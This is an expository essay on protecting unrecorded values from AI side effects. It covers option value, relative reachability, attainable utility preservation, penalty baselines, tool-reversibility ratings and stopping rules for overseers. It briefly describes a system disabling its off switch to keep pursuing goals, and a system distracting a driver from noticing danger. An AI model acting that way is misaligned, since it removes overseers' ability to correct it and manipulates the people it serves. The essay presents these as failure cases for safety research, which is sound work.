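In the 1970s, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what flexibility is worth when one choice is irreversible. Suppose a developer can build on some land now, for a gain of 10, or later, for a gain of 8. The land has a 0.2 chance of holding something worth 40, which building would destroy. By the later date, the developer will know whether it does.

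| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 |
| Preserve forever | 0.2 × 40 | 8 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 8 | 14.4 |

A developer who compared only the first two plans would build. Waiting is better than both, because the developer keeps the land if it turns out to be precious and builds if it doesn't. The chance to learn adds 6.4 to the value of preserving the land now.

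If the precious thing is a value that nobody has named, someone still has to supply its probability (0.2) and its utility (40), the same two numbers that a catch-all needs. Rough figures can be enough, however. If p is the probability that something is there and v is its utility, waiting is better than building now whenever p(v − 8) is more than 2. If v is 40, waiting is better at any probability above 6.25 per cent. If the probability is only 1 per cent, v would have to be more than 208.

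Waiting can protect values that no one has named. A developer who leaves the land alone preserves everything on it, including what no one has a word for. The developer has to say which land to leave alone, but not what is valuable about it.

The calculation also assumes that the developer will learn what is there. Suppose that when the land holds something precious, the developer has a probability q of discovering it in time, and builds if it does not. Waiting is then worth 8 + 6.4q, which is more than 10 only if q is above 31 per cent. For an attribute that has never varied, q may be much lower, though building on a small corner of the land first might raise it.

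### Penalties for closing off options

A system that acts on its own makes too many choices for an overseer to weigh each one like this. Researchers have therefore tried to build the same caution into the objective, as a penalty on *side effects*, the changes a task doesn't require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β·d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the system has moved the world from a baseline and β sets the penalty's strength. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from taking a shortcut through a vase, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

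Their measure is called *relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is 1 if the system is already in y, falls with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if the system can never get there. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and |S| the number of possible states, then

d(s; b) = (1 ÷ |S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

One penalty for side effects is the average loss of reachability over all states. An older measure considered only whether the system could get back to the baseline. It gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible step, so if a system had to break one vase, breaking a hundred more added no penalty.

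Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could go on to earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The system then maximises

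R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the ordinary reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. The hope is that destructive actions interfere with many goals at once. Someone who breaks a factory's machine makes it harder to produce almost anything, including whatever the owners really wanted. AUP also penalises gains in ability. Otherwise a system about to be switched off could disable the switch without penalty, since staying on would leave it better able to pursue nearly every goal.

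The resemblance to Kreps is clearest in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). Apart from scaling, its basic method gives a state s the reward Σᵢ F(i)·Vᵢ(s), where F(i) is the chance that the next task will be i and Vᵢ(s) is how well the system could do that task starting from s. A state corresponds to a menu, and the possible tasks correspond to future tastes. But Kreps infers the tastes from a person's choices, whereas Krakovna and colleagues assume that every state is equally likely to be the next goal.

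### How the penalties performed

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each allowing a different mistake, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The full version behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability, as they implemented it, failed in two, though they expected it to pass if it used AUP's other design choices. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports the idea that many goals depend on the same things.

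*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes a larger test in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The researchers measured side effects by how much the system disturbed green cells, which the reward didn't cover. The method used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the system had observed while moving at random. In one series of tests, the system earned 98 per cent of an ordinary system's reward with just over half of its side effects. But on one task the method removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on another the system earned less reward. With a strong enough penalty, the system stopped moving.

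This is encouraging for unnamed values, because nobody told the system about green cells. But the cells were visible on its screen, and the auxiliary goal came from that screen.

Every such penalty also needs a baseline, and each obvious choice has produced strange behaviour.

| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing changes that others cause | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
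| The world if the system had never acted | Undoing its own good work | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the reward, then putting it back |
| The world if the system had skipped its latest action | Leaving delayed harm alone | Going out and leaving the door open, so that the wind knocks over a vase |

In the last example, a penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase against the system as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues preferred the third baseline in 2018, and in 2020 recommended the second for their new method. The examples suggest why the choice is hard. A system should undo the effect of opening the door but not the effect of saving the vase, because people want only the second effect, and a baseline cannot determine which effects people want.

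*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) changes how the penalty combines with the rest of the objective by making low impact one of five ranked goals. Low impact ranks below deference to people, access to the off switch and truthfulness, but above the task. The paper measures impact with a version of AUP that uses the system's beliefs about the state. Ranking prevents a large task reward from outweighing the penalty. But a strict ranking would also let the smallest avoidable impact outweigh the whole task, so a useful system would need to tolerate small impacts.

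Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from several small language models. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. The penalty's strength, λ, changes after each step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the loss just observed, α is the average loss the overseer will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. They prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

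They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with 13 categories of ethical violation. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower reward, but the stricter targets lowered it considerably. The proof requires someone to observe the loss and assumes that the default action is harmless. An unnamed value is absent from the loss, so the penalty would keep weakening while a system harmed only that value. With η at 0.1 and a target of 10 per cent, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and every step with no recorded loss lowers it by 0.01. Overman and Bayati also say that the method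 suits rare catastrophes less well, because it controls an average.

### What the description of the world leaves out

Turner claims in *Reframing Impact* that a good measure of impact could restrain a powerful system "without assuming anything about the objective". That may be true, but the penalties still rely on assumptions about how the system describes the world.

Suppose the recommender can merge many small discussion groups into one large feed. Merging permanently destroys a community. Engagement can be high or low, and the system can switch between the two at any time. To keep the numbers simple, let reachability be 1 for any state the system can still get to and 0 for the rest. The penalty for merging then depends on which facts the description contains.

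| Facts in the description | States reachable without merging | States reachable after merging | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement and community | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Engagement only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Engagement, community and a permanent log entry | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a site with a community and a site without one are the same state, so merging incurs no penalty. AUP fails the same way if its auxiliary goals assign rewards to the described states. A thousand random goals would be no better than five, because none could assign the two sites different rewards.

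The third row shows the opposite problem. Writing the log entry also halves the number of reachable states, so it carries the same penalty as destroying the community. Weighting all states equally also means that each further loss adds less to the penalty. If a description lists ten vases, breaking the first adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help with the log entry and the vases, but people would again have to judge what matters.

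The penalty can still protect a value indirectly. If destroying the community also made high engagement impossible, the description with engagement alone would lose one of its two states, and the penalty would be 0.5. An unnamed value is therefore safer when more of what the system describes depends on it. This is also a reason to prefer auxiliary goals drawn from raw observations, as in SafeLife, to goals drawn from a short list of metrics. Raw observations may contain traces of a value that nobody has noticed, although they contain nothing about the happiness of a user who never posts.

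Turner's essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues that an event has a large impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, however much it changes the world. On this view, the exact description of the world matters less, and Turner accepts almost any ontology "as long as it lets you represent what you care about". That condition may not hold when a value has no name. One commenter objects that a system would need a detailed understanding of human values to calculate this kind of impact. Another replies that a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals should do less damage than a slightly wrong main goal. The reply is reasonable for small errors, since the system doesn't push the auxiliary goals to extremes, but leaving a value out of the description altogether is a larger error.

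The comments also raise a problem for a system that tries to preserve people's ability to get what they want, as measured by their own estimate. If someone is about to realise that they are driving towards a cliff, the realisation will lower their estimate, so the system would have a reason to distract them.

Developers of AI agents face a practical version of this problem. Agents change files and databases through software tools, and developers want to know which changes they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those with irreversible effects. They put any tool missing from their registry in the most severe class by default, and a person then has to approve its use. This default is sensible, but it doesn't help when a tool in the registry has an unknown effect.

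One of their experiments shows how a perfect recovery can destroy something valuable. An agent creates a table in a database, and someone else later adds a row to it. Deleting the table makes the database look exactly as it did before the agent acted, but also erases the new row. People also disagree about what counts as an effect. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, and agreed with only 75. Sufi moved 67 of the other 73 tools into a more severe class, partly because the review counted more of the ways outsiders might see a change.

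*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible a tool call is. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, say 0.9. If people can only compensate for the action, the method reduces that weight according to the kind of loss that remains. A loss of 0.3 would give 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Somebody has to list the kinds of loss beforehand, so the score will be too high if compensation leaves a loss that is not on the list.

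### Stopping when things seem worse

Another approach, which Neth calls "chill optimization", uses people's overall sense of how things are going and needs no description of the world. The overseer gives the system the best proxy they can build and watches. If things seem to get worse overall, the overseer stops the system, tries to build a better proxy and starts again. The overseer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. In the recommender example, a designer who stopped at the right moment could have reached the optimum.

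Neth concedes that the procedure may stop well short of the best state, and that it may leave the overseer worse off than at the start if utility falls immediately. The procedure also requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth considers building such a system more tractable than finding the right proxy for every state.

He worries most about whether people can tell that utility is falling. The effects of a proxy may be delayed, and a complex kind of utility may depend on factors nobody can measure. Suppose utility after t months is 100 + 6t − t². It starts at 100, peaks at 109 in month 3, then falls faster each month.

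| What the overseer notices | Month they stop | Utility then |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall, at once | 4 | 108 |
| Only a fall of 5 or more from the peak, at once | 6 | 100 |
| Any fall, three months late | 7 | 93 |
| Only a fall of 5 or more, three months late | 9 | 73 |

In this example, a dull sense of loss cancels the entire gain, and a three-month delay leaves the overseer worse off than before. The two together are much worse than either alone. The result in the second row also depends on the overseer remembering the peak, which shifting baselines make less likely when the decline is slow.

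Neth also points out that utility can fall for reasons unrelated to the system. A natural disaster might make life worse while the proxy is working well, and the overseer would then stop a system that was helping. Good luck elsewhere can also hide the harm a system does. Suppose that each month has a 10 per cent chance of seeming worse for unrelated reasons. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 72 per cent. An overseer who waited for two bad months in a row would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent, but would notice real harm a month later.

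Comparing sites the system runs with sites it doesn't would help more. A disaster that affects all the sites will make people on every site feel worse, while harm from the system will appear only where it runs. The overseer can see that people on one group of sites are less content without having a name for what is missing, but this requires leaving some sites alone from the beginning.

### What each scheme costs and requires

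| Scheme | What it gives up | What someone must supply | Unnamed values it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The extra gain from acting now | A rough idea of how likely and how large a surprise is, and what to leave alone | Those that nobody discovers during the wait |
| Penalties on side effects | From almost no reward to all of it, depending on the strength | A description of the world or a set of goals, a baseline and a strength | Those outside the description |
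| Approval for steps that people cannot undo | Time and attention | A list of each tool's effects | Those affected in ways that are not on the list |
| Stopping on felt loss | Progress lost to false alarms and early stops | A prompt and reliable sense of whether things are getting worse | Those whose loss nobody feels |

These losses are hard to compare because they come from different settings. AUP's small loss of reward in SafeLife is weak evidence of how much a business would lose by using it. The methods' requirements are easier to compare. Penalties depend on what the system can represent, and stopping depends on what people can feel, so an overseer who uses both can protect some values that either alone would miss.

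The two also work better together because a late alarm does less harm when people can undo what has happened. In the example with the months, an overseer who noticed the decline in month 7 but could restore the state of month 3 would recover the full 109. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the related point that when agents receive new instructions partway through a task, their ability to adapt depends on how much of their work they can reverse. One remedy is to postpone irreversible steps. If 90 per cent of an agent's steps are reversible, about five steps in a 50-step task are not. Moving those five to the end gives people more time to notice a problem. For the recommender, merging the groups would come last, because restoring the old software would not bring the members back.

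Some values are missing from the system's description and also decline without anyone feeling it. Of these schemes, only leaving part of the world alone protects such values, and only in that part. If a site's communities are much alike, keeping the system away from one in ten gives up about a tenth of its benefits. The overseer has to decide whether one in ten is enough without knowing what those communities are preserving.
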